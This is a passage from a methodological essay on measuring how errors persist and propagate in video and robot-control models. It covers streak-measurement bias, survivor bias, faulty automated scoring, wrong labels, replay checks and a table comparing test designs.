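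Short recordings can hide clustered errors. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that a common way of measuring streaks is biased, especially in short sequences. Suppose a model is independently wrong on half of all frames and is tested on many three-frame clips. If the tester calculates the share of errors followed by another error in each clip, then averages those shares across clips, the result is about 42% instead of 50%.

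Pooling the counts from all clips before dividing gives the correct 50% in this example. But if the clips differ in difficulty, the pooled figure will overstate how much one error influences the next. Neither calculation can replace a repaired copy.

### Runs that end early

Data on late steps comes only from runs that last long enough to reach them. Suppose half of all runs have a 5% chance of failing at each step and half have a 0.5% chance. The average failure rate starts at 2.75% but falls to 0.9% after 50 steps, because most of the fragile runs have already ended. Neither group has become more reliable. In a real test, this effect could cancel out a rise in errors caused by self-conditioning.

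Comparing copies of a run that contain a planted error with copies where the error is repaired can still be misleading if the tester looks only at survivors. The planted error may end fragile runs early, so the runs that remain are hardier than those in the repaired group. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* describes the same problem in medical trials, where the patients still at risk in the treatment and control groups become different over time. The comparison should therefore include the share of all branched runs that have failed by each step.

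Every late result should appear with the number of runs still available. In Wu and colleagues' test of the adversarial patch, that number fell from 77 at onset to 69 five chunks later, while the recovery rate fell from 78% to 36%. The missing runs can't explain this drop, because even if the robot could have recovered in all eight of them, the later rate would have been 43%.

### Silence and faulty scoring

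An error that disappears from the model's replies may still be in its memory. To check for this, the tester should copy the run at set delays and ask the copy directly about the false claim, using the same question for every version. Asking the copy keeps the question from helping the original run correct itself. The scoring needs separate categories for the true claim, the false claim, a vague answer and no answer.

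A scoring model's mistakes can distort measured error durations more than the change in average accuracy suggests. Suppose the scoring model wrongly marks 2% of system B's right answers as errors. B's measured accuracy falls only from 90% to about 88%. But in 1,000 frames, this adds about 18 false errors, nearly all one frame long, to the two real ones, which last 50 frames on average. About 90% of the reported errors would then seem to end almost immediately.

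Wrong reference labels can have the opposite effect. If a wrong label covers a minute of video, a model that answers correctly throughout will seem to have made a minute-long error. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) checked 100 supposed failures of a VLM on questions about images. It found that 45 were clear model errors, 37 had stored labels that the image contradicted, and 18 were ambiguous.

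People should therefore check a sample of the scores, including answers marked right, without knowing which copy each answer came from. The scoring program needs checking too. Serval's original program gave each reply only one label, so a wrong counter hid any lower-priority mistakes. After an outside review, he rescored every part of every reply separately.

### Restored runs

Before changing anything, the tester should put each saved run through the replay test that Wu and colleagues used. If the model keeps a history, the saved state has to include its cache, memory and random-number state as well as the scene. If the system can't repeat a run exactly, the tester can at least run several unchanged continuations to see how much of the difference between copies is due to chance.

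Identical results on repeated runs don't prove that the model is running as its developers intended. OpenVLA-OFT needs a modified version of a standard software library, and Wu and colleagues warn that the version number alone doesn't distinguish it from the ordinary one. They reproduced the model's published results on undisturbed tasks before starting their experiments. Without this check, a tester could blame the model for poor recovery caused by a faulty installation.

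### Choosing a design

The full protocol is expensive, and some questions need only part of it.

| Design | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate clips, with a fresh context each time | Errors on the current frames | Any effect of an earlier error |
| One long recording, with the model's own answers kept | How errors cluster and how long they last | Whether earlier errors or hard frames cause the clusters |
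| Two videos with different pasts and the same ending | Whether the model uses evidence from the past | Whether an earlier answer affects a later one |
| Corrupted frames followed by clean ones, beside an uncorrupted run | Harm that outlasts the corruption | Whether the old frames or the old answers carry it |
| The model's own history beside a repaired one | Harm from its earlier wrong answers | Harm from a changed scene |
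| A planted error with a long follow-up | Persistence, correction, recurrence and later errors | How often the model makes that error itself |
| Undisturbed closed-loop rollouts | How often the task succeeds | Whether errors propagated, and by which route |
| A saved scene, resumed after a disturbance ends | Harm that remains in the scene | The role of memory, unless the tester changes that too |
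| Right or wrong memory crossed with an on-course or displaced scene | The separate and joint effects of the two routes | How often these combinations occur in normal use |
| Logs of a real incident | The order of events in one failure | How often the same error does no harm |
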